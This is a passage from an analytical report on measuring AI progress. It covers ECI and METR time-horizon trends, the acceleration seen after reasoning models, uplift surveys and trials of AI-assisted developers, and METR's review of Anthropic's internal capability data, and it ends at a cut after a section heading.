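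Chip sales are easier to track, and their growth has not kept accelerating. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly 6-fold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, but has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a pause before NVIDIA's next generation of chips. The world's total capacity, including chips from earlier years, grew 2.6-fold in the latest year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

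Training compute can grow faster than the supply of chips only if the largest runs use a rising share of that supply or last longer. A run of 10²⁷ operations would use about 1% of the computing that all the world's chips at the end of 2025 could do in three months. If training compute grows 5-fold a year and the world's total computing capacity grows 2.5-fold, that share doubles every year and reaches 100% in less than seven years. Growth in the largest runs would have to slow before then, because several companies compete for the same chips and also need them to serve their customers.

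## The faster rise in AI capability scores since 2024

The computing power used to train leading language models has grown at a fairly steady rate since 2020, but the models' scores on the ECI and METR's time horizon began to rise faster in 2024. This roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI released the first two, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. The acceleration in coding and mathematics is fairly well established, but its size depends a good deal on which earlier models a forecaster counts.

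### How the ECI compares models

No single benchmark can track AI for long. Early models fail nearly every question on a hard test, later models pass nearly every question on an easy one, and companies rarely run old models on new tests. The ECI gets around this with item response theory, a method that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. It gives every model an ability, θ, and every benchmark a difficulty, b, and a slope, a. The model's expected score is

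p = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores rise with ability around that point. A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores. Epoch AI's mathematics index applies the same formula to individual questions instead of whole benchmarks.

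Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.2. On the first, model A scores 50% and model B scores 88%, which puts B's capability score 10 points above A's. On the second, B scores 12% and model C scores 50%, which puts C 10 points above B. C is therefore 20 points above A, although A and C were never tested on the same benchmark.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR uses almost the same formula, but takes a task's difficulty from the time humans need for it. Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, attempt most of the tasks, and METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times. For other tasks it relies on estimates. An AI agent (a model with tools that let it work through many steps) then attempts each task six times. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the last step is to fit a curve for the agent's chance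 of success:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is how long the task takes a human, h is the time horizon, and β measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%.

A two-hour horizon means that an agent is predicted to succeed about half the time on tasks that take people two hours. It doesn't measure how long the agent works, and the chance of success on a particular two-hour task can be far from 50%. METR originally estimated GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

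### Epoch AI's test of eight curves

In April 2026, Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures by fitting eight curves to each. The measures were the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, Epoch's own mathematics index and an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models solve by writing code. In the table, y is the score, t is time and the other letters are constants.

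| Curve | Formula | Progress it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | Steady |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | A possible jump and change of slope with reasoning models |
| Piecewise line | One line, or two that meet | A possible change of slope at a date the data choose |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Very gentle acceleration |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Yearly gains that grow by a fixed amount |
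| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Acceleration whose strength depends on p |
| Exponential | a + b·exp(ct) | Yearly gains that grow by a fixed percentage |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | An infinite score at t₀ |

Since the time horizons are already logarithms, the exponential curve means double-exponential growth in the horizon itself.

A flexible curve can fit past data well and still predict badly, so Epoch AI compared the curves by their forecasts, using a method called expanding-window cross-validation. For the ECI, Epoch AI first fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and compared its predictions for the next six months with the actual scores. It then added the next model, refitted the curves and repeated the process to the end of the data. The best curve was the one with the smallest average error, with large errors given extra weight.

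Epoch AI repeated the test with four versions of the data, including one with only the main releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It also removed single models, or blocks of a tenth of the daily data, to check whether the best curve changed. It counted another curve among the best if that curve came first in at least 5% of these reruns.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), METR's time horizon and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence of acceleration. Across the three, fitting separate trends to reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started at a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. WeirdML scores showed no acceleration, and a single line fitted them best.

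The three measures score many of the same models, and the ECI also includes mathematics benchmarks, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent measures would be. Separating reasoning models from the rest also relies on hindsight. A forecaster in June 2024 could not have fitted a separate trend line for reasoning models, because no company had released one. The test is good evidence that a break occurred, but not that anyone could have predicted it from earlier scores.

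Several of the curves that bend upward also did well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate or rule out a hyperbola. Such curves differ little over six months. Suppose the best score is 155 at the start of 2026 and rising by 14 points a year. In the next six months it would gain 7 points on a straight line and 8.4 on a hyperbola that reaches infinity at the start of 2029. That 1.4-point difference is about as large as the usual distance between a record-setting model and the trend line, so one forecast can hardly separate the two curves. The difference grows to 7 points after a year and becomes infinite after three. Epoch AI chose six months because its data covered too short a period for many longer forecasts.

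### The size of the break

Epoch AI fitted the two ECI lines again with data from 1 September 2026. Scores rose by 6 points a year for non-reasoning models and 14 for reasoning models. When the first reasoning models came out, the reasoning line was almost 5 points above the non-reasoning line, or about nine months of progress at the old rate. By June 2026, it was about 18 points above an extension of the non-reasoning line. Most of that gap therefore comes from the steeper slope rather than the initial jump.

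The earlier slope is much less certain than the later one. Epoch AI's earlier trend line starts in March 2023 with GPT-4, which scored 126.2, about 3 points above the line. The next record, set by Claude 3 Opus almost a year later, was only 0.3 points higher. Starting with an unusually high score makes later growth look slow, just as AlphaGo Zero made growth in training compute look slow after 2018. Without GPT-4, a line through the other nine non-reasoning records rises by about 11 points a year, so the line for reasoning models is only about 1.3 times as steep. Leaving out the first reasoning model barely changes the later slope.

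Dropping GPT-4 probably goes too far, because it leaves only one year of data and excludes a real lull. The later non-reasoning models may also have benefited from some of the same new training methods. Epoch AI warns that the division between reasoning and non-reasoning models is not clean, since companies began using more computing power per answer and more reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts) at about the same time. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, from December 2025, also included models from before 2023 and found that scores rose about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. A near-doubling is a reasonable estimate, but that analysis put the break five months before the first reasoning model, so reasoning models may not be the whole cause.

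After the break, the ECI record rose by about 15 points a year in two successive periods, which does not show that progress kept accelerating. It rose by 13.4 points in the eleven months from o1-mini to GPT-5, and by 12.5 points in the ten months from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The hyperbola in the example above would have gained about 8 points in the first period and 12 in the second. The ECI data cover only public models, so they can't rule out the later speed-up that METR reported inside Anthropic.

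### METR's shorter doubling time

METR's first estimates, in March 2025, showed time horizons doubling about every seven months since 2019. Early signs of faster growth were hard to interpret. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published in August 2025, Greenblatt (2025) estimated a doubling time of about 135 days for that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically. Greenblatt judged that progress was probably somewhat faster than before, but not by much. Reasoning models had been available for eleven months by then.

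METR's estimates showed a sharper acceleration after it revised its tasks in January 2026. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the number of tasks rose from 170 to 228, and those that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. The estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for the period since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for the period since 2024. The estimate for the whole period stayed at about 196 days, partly because METR kept its old estimates for the earliest models.

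The change came from re-measuring existing models. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the trend steeper by lowering its start and raising its end. METR thinks the new tasks are better overall but probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. Forecasters should therefore assume that the choice of tasks could change the measured doubling time by 20% or so.

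The time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. It found that tasks taking humans 30 minutes were hardly harder for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

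This may exaggerate the 2024 break in the trend. The best models crossed the easy stretch between early 2023, when GPT-4 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes, and February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour. But growth has remained fast beyond that stretch. METR's latest update suggests a horizon of about 40 hours in November 2026, which would mean doubling about every four months since February 2025. Fithian's result can't explain that growth, because difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time above 30 minutes.

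Errors in the human times matter less for the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for failed human attempts and for tasks with few or no human successes. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A systematic error in human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the slope. The slope could still be biased if METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test.

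### Why long horizons are hard to measure

METR warns that its estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with the Time Horizon 1.1 tasks. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails. Once the model can do most of the longest tasks, the estimate depends on how the fitted curve continues beyond them. The human times for these tasks are also rough, because METR had measured them for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

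Claude Opus 4.6 was already close to this limit in February 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts its time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Todd's figure of 14 hours for the same model is well inside that range. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. A ceiling mainly makes the latest points in a fitted time horizon noisy, whereas it hides progress on an ordinary percentage score because no model can exceed 100%. Those latest points are the ones a forecaster most needs when looking for a new acceleration.

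Adding longer tasks helps, but time horizons may still stop being a useful measure. Cotra points out that people can usually divide a month-long software project into smaller pieces, while a one-hour debugging task is hard to divide. If most long projects are collections of week-long tasks, a model that can reliably do a week's work might soon manage projects of almost any length, and its time horizon would shoot up after only a small gain in ability. Cotra doubts that dividing projects this way will fully work, because dividing a large project cleanly can itself be a long task. Still, a sudden rise in horizons beyond a few weeks would be weak evidence of acceleration without support from another measure.

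In November 2026, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones to its test set. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the results. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week (40 hours). Faisal estimates that this task length doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows roughly tenfold a year. Most of the human times in the new set are estimates, so the 40-hour figure is approximate.

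### Cotra's forecast for 2026

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the best time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Cotra gave a 20% chance that it would be below about 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be above about 40. The longest horizon measured at the time was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. The trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December, and Cotra raised this estimate a little in case growth had sped up.

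Opus 4.6 reached a time horizon of about 12 hours in February. This did not exceed Cotra's forecast, but more than half of the doublings she expected had happened in the first weeks of the year. On 5 March, Cotra called the software forecasts "much too conservative" and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of 2026.

METR's November figure of about 40 hours is at the top of the range Cotra forecast in January and far below the revised guess from March. The January forecast was clearly too low, and the March one looks too high unless a model tested before the end of the year does much better. The table shows how much the forecast depended on the period used to fit the trend. It projects forward from the revised estimate of 5.3 hours for Opus 4.5 in November 2025, using each of the doubling times METR published in January.

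| Trend fitted to models since | Doubling time | Implied horizon on 20 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 19 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 36 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 90 hours |

The trend since 2023 came closest. The full-history trend missed most of the acceleration, while the trend from the two most recent years predicted more than double the actual result. This is only one case, and METR's tasks changed between the forecast and the result. But it suggests that a forecaster who suspects a recent break should give the new slope substantial weight without assuming that the fastest recent pace will continue.

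### Coding and mathematics

The ECI, the mathematics index and METR's original tasks rely heavily on work with answers a computer can check, which is the most serious objection to a general claim of acceleration. AI companies target coding and mathematics partly for that reason. A program can run the code or compare the answer, reward the model and repeat this many times. Reinforcement learning is much harder to apply when success is vague or takes months to judge, as in choosing a research direction.

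WeirdML loosely fits this objection. It gives models five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, and companies have not focused on this setting in recent training. That could explain why its scores did not start rising faster. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so its analysis could easily have missed a real acceleration.

Models perform worse on messier work than their scores might suggest. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have the highest ECI scores, but Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that neither met Epoch AI's standard for an employee on Epoch's own work tasks. Naam makes a similar complaint about time horizons on work inside AI companies.

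METR's November tests included tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed evaluations of AI systems that METR's staff might use in their research. The staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

These results measure how good the models are, and a model can be poor at designing evaluations and still be improving quickly. Faisal reports that a year earlier METR had rated every model "clearly below the bar" on that task, while Anthropic's Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar". METR has also found roughly exponential growth in time horizons in several other fields, though from very different starting levels. These findings don't show whether judgment improved faster after 2024 than before,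 because there are too few tasks that test judgment and almost no results for older models.

The gains in coding and mathematics from targeted training are real, and they matter because software is a large industry and AI research involves a lot of coding. But targeted training limits what forecasters can infer about other work, and it may also limit how long the faster rate lasts. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a sizeable share of spending on computing power. Companies can increase that share much faster than their total budgets only while it is small. METR's November figures still show roughly tenfold growth a year, so the predicted slowdown had not appeared by then.

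## How much faster AI makes its own developers: reports against measurements

AI companies use their models to write code, run experiments and fix faults while building the next models, so AI itself may have caused part of the faster rise in capability scores. The size of that part depends on uplift, the factor by which AI assistance multiplies a person's or team's output. A researcher with an uplift of 2 does two weeks of work in one. Most published uplift figures come from people's own estimates. In the best-known trial that compared such estimates with measured times, developers were wrong even about whether AI had made them faster.

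### METR's trials with open-source developers

METR ran that trial from February to June 2025 with 16 experienced developers. The developers supplied 246 real tasks from open-source projects (software whose code anyone can read and improve). They had worked on these projects for about five years on average. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. When allowed AI, most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

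The developers forecast that AI would cut their working time by 24%, while economists and machine-learning researchers forecast a cut of nearly 40%. After the trial, the developers believed that AI had saved them 20%, but tasks had taken 19% longer with AI. Their estimate implies an uplift of about 1.25, while METR's measurement implies about 0.84.

The slowdown is now a historical result, because it concerns early 2025 models and a small group of people working on code they knew very well. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* estimates what repeat trials might find if results varied between groups of developers as much as they do between medical or economic trials. The estimates range from 55% less time with AI to 193% more. The gap between the believed and measured effects will probably stay relevant for longer than the slowdown itself.

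In February, METR (2026) published a follow-up study of 57 developers, ten of them from the original trial, working on more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI (95% confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the newcomers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more), so neither result rules out zero effect.

METR thinks its measurements understate the true savings because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join the study, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One admitted avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it. If a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI halves the time for four of them and saves 5% on the other six, the overall saving is 23%. But if the developer holds back those four, METR records a saving of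 5%.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Others ran several agents at once and couldn't say how long each task had taken. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the data suggest "material acceleration", but METR's original account calls the data only very weak evidence of the size of the speedup. AI was probably saving these developers time by late 2025, but the trial can't show how much.

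METR has since tried a design in which participants can't hold back tasks. In its pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published in November, every participant had eight hours to make the same model-training script run faster, using a randomly assigned model. Participants with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This is a large difference given that Opus 4.6 was only about four months older. But nobody worked without AI, so the pilot compares two models and doesn't measure total uplift. It also covers a single task with an easily measured goal, the kind of work that suits AI best.

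### What Anthropic's staff reported

Anthropic's staff have reported much larger gains. In August 2025, 132 of its engineers and researchers put their average productivity gain at 50%, an uplift of 1.5. When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it asked 16 staff members, who reported gains from 30% to 700%. Todd reports a median uplift of 2 and a mean of 2.5 for this group. Without the highest answer, the mean would have been about 2.2. For Mythos Preview, released two months later, Todd reports a geometric mean of 4.

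Todd notes that a rise from 2 to 4 that quickly would be about 16-fold growth a year, but doubts the absolute figures and thinks the respondents were disproportionately heavy users of AI. Todd cites Greenblatt's estimate of an uplift of about 1.6 for Mythos. The trend is also doubtful, because it compares a median with a geometric mean, both from small, informal surveys.

Anthropic also asked whether Mythos could replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. One of 18 respondents said it already could, and four gave it a 50% chance with three more months of work on the tools around it. Nobody had thought this possible for Opus 4.6. Anthropic suspected the numbers would fall if it discussed the answers further with respondents. The question is also a poor measure of uplift, because a model could double everyone's output and still be unable to replace anyone.

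In May 2026, METR criticised Anthropic's use of the February survey as evidence that Opus 4.6 was far from automating research. METR objected to the small sample, the framing and the coarse answer options, and cited its own research on how badly people answer such questions. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based that judgment on other evidence, such as its own tests. These weaknesses make the survey's high uplift figures as uncertain as its reassuring answers about replacement.

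A larger sample removes only some of these problems. METR surveyed 349 technical workers, and the median reported change in the value of their work from using AI was 1.4 to 2 times, which METR suspects is too high. METR distinguishes this uplift in value from uplift on old tasks and uplift on new tasks. Suppose a researcher spends four hours using AI to build an interactive chart that would have taken 40 hours by hand. The uplift on this new task is 10. But if the chart is only as useful as what the researcher used to produce in six hours, the uplift in value is 1.5. A researcher asked only "how much more productive are you?" could honestly give either number.

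### Eight times as much code

Anthropic also reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day into the company's shared code base in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. The multiple had been 2.5 in the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 in the first quarter of 2026. These figures don't depend on anyone's impressions, but much of a researcher's work isn't coding, so research didn't necessarily speed up eightfold.

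Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues that it does imply an uplift above 2. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. Kwa starts from a standard economic formula, in which R is research output, C is code and N is everything else a researcher produces, such as ideas, plans and interpretations:

R = C^α × N^(1−α)

Here α is the share of working time that researchers spent on code before AI, which Kwa takes to be about half. If C rises eightfold and N stays the same, R rises by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

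If each piece of research needed fixed amounts of code and thought, even instant coding would free only half of a researcher's time and at most double research output. Code output could at most double too, since any further code would be useless. But researchers merged eight times as much code, and Kwa argues that if they use their time sensibly, the extra code must have had some value. They might, for example, run more tests instead of thinking longer about which test to run.

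Kwa therefore uses a more general formula in which code can replace other work to varying degrees. The table shows the formula's results for eight times as much code, again assuming that coding once took up half of the time.

| How well code replaces other work | Speed-up in coding | Share of time now spent coding | Overall uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly (elasticity of 0.5) | 23× | 17% | 2.7 |
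| Moderately (elasticity of 1) | 8× | 50% | 2.8 |
| Well (elasticity of 2) | 4.8× | 83% | 2.9 |

The uplift barely changes because the two effects nearly cancel. When code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers spend less time coding, so only an enormous speed-up could explain how much code they produced. That speed-up frees a lot of time for other work.

The result is much more sensitive to the share of their time that researchers used to spend coding. If it was a third, the simple formula gives an uplift of exactly 2, and if it was a quarter, about 1.7. AI also tends to write longer code. In METR's 2025 trial, developers added somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.8 times as long as it needs to be, the real increase is about 4.4-fold and the uplift is 2.1. If half of what remains has no value for research, the uplift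 falls to 1.5.

Longer code probably can't explain the rise from 2.5 to 8 times, because AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code at the start of that period. Less useful code could explain more of it. As coding takes less effort, people build things they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand, and Kwa reports seeing a lot of this at METR. Staff may also write more code because they enjoy it or because their employer counts it. The developers in the 2025 trial used AI even when it slowed them down, which is a reason to doubt that people always choose what makes them most productive.

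Kwa's central estimate, after considering such problems, is about 2.5. The model also assumes that AI helps only with code, which would make the estimate too low. An uplift between 1.5 and 2.5 seems a reasonable reading of the code figures, but they don't firmly establish that it exceeds 2.

### OpenAI's figures on research work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported in September that agents in its research organisation ran for a total of 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday, up from less than one before June. OpenAI published a second report under the same title in November. By then, agents were running for 5.7 workdays per researcher per day, an elevenfold increase, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

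The amount of text that agents produce has grown even faster. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as much output in June 2026 as in November 2025. None of this measures research progress, since an agent that repeats a failed attempt for eight hours still adds a full workday to the count.

OpenAI's researchers have also been running more experiments. In August, the number per active experimenter was the highest since the company began counting in January 2025. OpenAI links this to its coding agents but notes that its computing power had also grown a lot, which would let people run more experiments even without the agents.

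A less obvious sign that AI was really helping is that researchers asked one another for help less often. Posts declined in one of the main internal channels for technical support, and one team ended its office hours for researchers with broken experiments. These are anecdotes from inside the company, but inflated output can't easily explain them.

The most informative figures show how often agents finish tasks without human intervention. The first two rows of the table come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The last two come from applying METR's time-horizon curve to those success rates, assuming that every task in a band has the band's midpoint length on a logarithmic scale.

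| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 human hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 human hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied length at 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied length at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The success rates rose substantially, but OpenAI warns that the figures don't isolate improvements in the models, because researchers may also have got better at choosing what to delegate. Between August and mid-October, success rates ranged from 79% for watching training runs for problems to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users, so a change in the mix of tasks could move the average even if the models stayed the same.

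The Rundown AI reports that researchers still complained about agents' judgment and about "AI slop". In the cases OpenAI sampled, they credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra but said Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. If they are right, AI had begun to contribute to more than coding.

### Naam's comparison with benchmarks

Naam compared the success rates at OpenAI and Google with extrapolations of METR's time horizon. An extrapolation from ECI scores puts the 80% time horizon of the best models on 1 September at 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times as long as the real tasks that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time, and 177 times as long as those at Google. These ratios imply task lengths of about 12 minutes at OpenAI, close to the 16 minutes in the table above, and about 9 minutes at Google.

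The 26.7-hour horizon at 80% success looks too high even by METR's own tests. METR's November results suggest a horizon of about 40 hours at 50% success, and the horizon at 80% is usually much shorter. For Mythos, Todd expected about 6 hours at 80%, against 40 at 50%. The ratio of 133 is therefore partly due to an error in the extrapolation. Naam's ratios for matched models, 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google, are fairer. At 50% success, METR's 40 hours is about 18 times the 2.2 hours in the table.

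Some of the remaining gap comes from what counts as failure. OpenAI doesn't count a task as a success if a person stepped in, even if the work then succeeded. In its September report, OpenAI found that more than half of successful tasks in the 4–8 hour band had involved at least one intervention. METR's agents also work alone, but their instructions are clear and complete, so they need less clarification.

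Critics have pointed out to Naam that real tasks can also be impossible, for instance because the idea behind an experiment is wrong. This matters most at 80% success, because even a small share of impossible tasks makes up much of the 20% of failures allowed. If 15% of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, the October figures would imply a task length of about 33 minutes at 80% success on the rest, twice the estimate in the table.

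The biggest difference may be in how human time is measured. METR usually times skilled people who are new to a project, whereas a researcher at OpenAI knows the company's code. In its first time-horizon study, METR found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as regular maintainers on a handful of METR's own software tasks. Dividing 40 hours by those factors gives 2.2 to 8 hours, which could account for most or even all of the gap at 50%. But it is unclear how much insider knowledge OpenAI assumed when estimating human time, and a few tasks are a weak basis for such a large correction.

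Naam also argues that real-world task lengths are growing far more slowly than the benchmark trend. The table supports this at 80% success, where the length rose by only about a quarter in seven months. But at 50% success it rose 2.6-fold, doubling about every five months, which is not much slower than the roughly four months on METR's tasks. Both results are rough because they come from fitting a curve to two broad bands, and the 80% lengths lie far outside those bands.

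Naam is right that a 40-hour horizon does not mean an employer can give an agent a week's work and expect it to be finished. The comparison is weaker evidence against fast progress. It suggests agents are improving at long tasks faster than they are becoming reliable on short ones.

### Impressions, activity and finished work

Impressions are most useful when a company repeatedly asks the same people the same question, because consistent exaggeration doesn't affect the trend. Correcting a single survey is harder, because nobody knows whether experienced users exaggerate as much as the developers in METR's 2025 trial, many of whom were new to Cursor. Those developers overestimated their uplift by a factor of about 1.5, and dividing the fourfold figure for Mythos by that would give 2.7.

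People may answer more carefully when asked about a concrete trade. OpenAI asked 101 people what they would give up to keep frontier agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If 60% of a team with agents is worth a full team without them, the uplift is about 1.7-fold. This estimate still rests on opinion, but it is less than half the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported for an older model.

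Activity figures show how much people rely on AI. They would rule out a large uplift if they were low, but even high figures can't confirm one. At OpenAI, agent running time rose elevenfold while the success rate on 2–4 hour tasks doubled over roughly the same months. The number of tasks agents finished may have grown much more than the success rate because researchers delegated more of them, but a count of finished tasks doesn't show how much those tasks mattered.

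Finished work is the best evidence if someone independent decides what counts as finished. OpenAI describes much of its research as an effort to build new improvements into its main models, so the number of such improvements per researcher, for a given amount of computing power, would be a good measure of uplift. The outputs covered in OpenAI's November report are lines of code, experiments and a capability score (the company's own version of the ECI). Lines of code and experiments measure activity rather than finished work. Capability scores do measure results, and METR used them to estimate Anthropic's pace, though METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. But scores also rise when a company trains with more computing power, so they can't isolate what AI adds to its developers' work.

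## The accelerations reported at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

Two sets of internal company data became public in November 2026, and both suggest that progress has sped up. Scores on Anthropic's AECI, its internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, have risen about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. OpenAI's models have improved at predicting unseen code about seven times as fast since February 2026 as before. The two findings measure different things, so they don't necessarily confirm each other, and each has a plausible explanation in which AI's help with research plays only a small part.

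### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic invited METR to examine its internal data, Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment from the companies it evaluates, though they give it free use of their models. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the review between 12 August and 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. It also saw figures on each stage of training and forecasts for a future model, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. But it did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its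 unreleased models.

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published assessment, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, with the stated aim of not helping other developers. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

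Outsiders therefore have one public chart and the judgment of people who saw much more. That judgment deserves some weight, partly because, according to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find much acceleration. Greenblatt, an outside researcher who has studied the question closely, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

The chart shows AECI scores for Anthropic's public models and a few unreleased ones. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to dprkay, who redrew the chart in several ways, the new rate is about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15.

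The interval describes chance variation under METR's main analysis, but other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. At 1.1, there would be hardly any acceleration to explain. METR's overall judgment is "around twice", and it says it would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, which would have exaggerated the later rise. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case 1.9 could still be accurate for Anthropic's own progress. Running old and new models from every developer on new, private tests would help show which explanation is right, because no developer could have tuned its models to those tests.

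### A level jump at Mythos

A one-time jump in capability at Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to selected users in April 2026, would also make the fitted slope steeper. Mythos was the first model in a new tier, larger than the Opus line. Anthropic calculated at the time that Mythos was 5.8 points above the trend of its earlier record-setting models, while Opus 4.7, a smaller model released soon afterwards, was only 1.0 above it. If better research methods had improved all the models Anthropic was building, Opus 4.7 would probably have been further above the trend.

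But a trend break fits Mythos almost as well. If the slope had doubled in October 2025, the best model of April 2026 would have been about 7 points above the old line, close to the 5.8 that Anthropic found. The models that came after Mythos are more informative. Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone are consistent with progress jumping once, at Mythos, and otherwise continuing at the old rate, but he thinks the unreleased models rule this out. Adding recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

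METR also rejects a jump alone as the explanation. dprkay's combination of a jump at Mythos and a slope 1.63 times as steep as before is harder to reject. A rough subtraction gives a similar answer. Scores now rise about 14 points a year faster than before, and a single jump of 5.8 points would account for two-fifths of the first year's extra gain. Without the jump, scores would have risen by about 23 points that year, or 1.5 times the earlier rate.

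Two of the unreleased models share dates with public models, and dprkay thinks they are different versions of the same pretrained models. They differ from the public versions by only 1.6 or 1.7 points, about three weeks of progress at the new rate. If dprkay is right, fewer separate models support the steep line than the chart seems to show.

New scores should settle this fairly soon if Anthropic keeps publishing them for its best models. In the twelve months after Mythos, the top score would rise by about 15 points if there was only a jump, 25 if dprkay's combination is right, and 29 if METR's steeper line continues. Record-setting models usually fall within a point or two of their trend, so a pure jump should be easy to recognise by April 2027. Distinguishing a 25-point rise from a 29-point rise will probably take longer.

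### Reasoning training that arrived late

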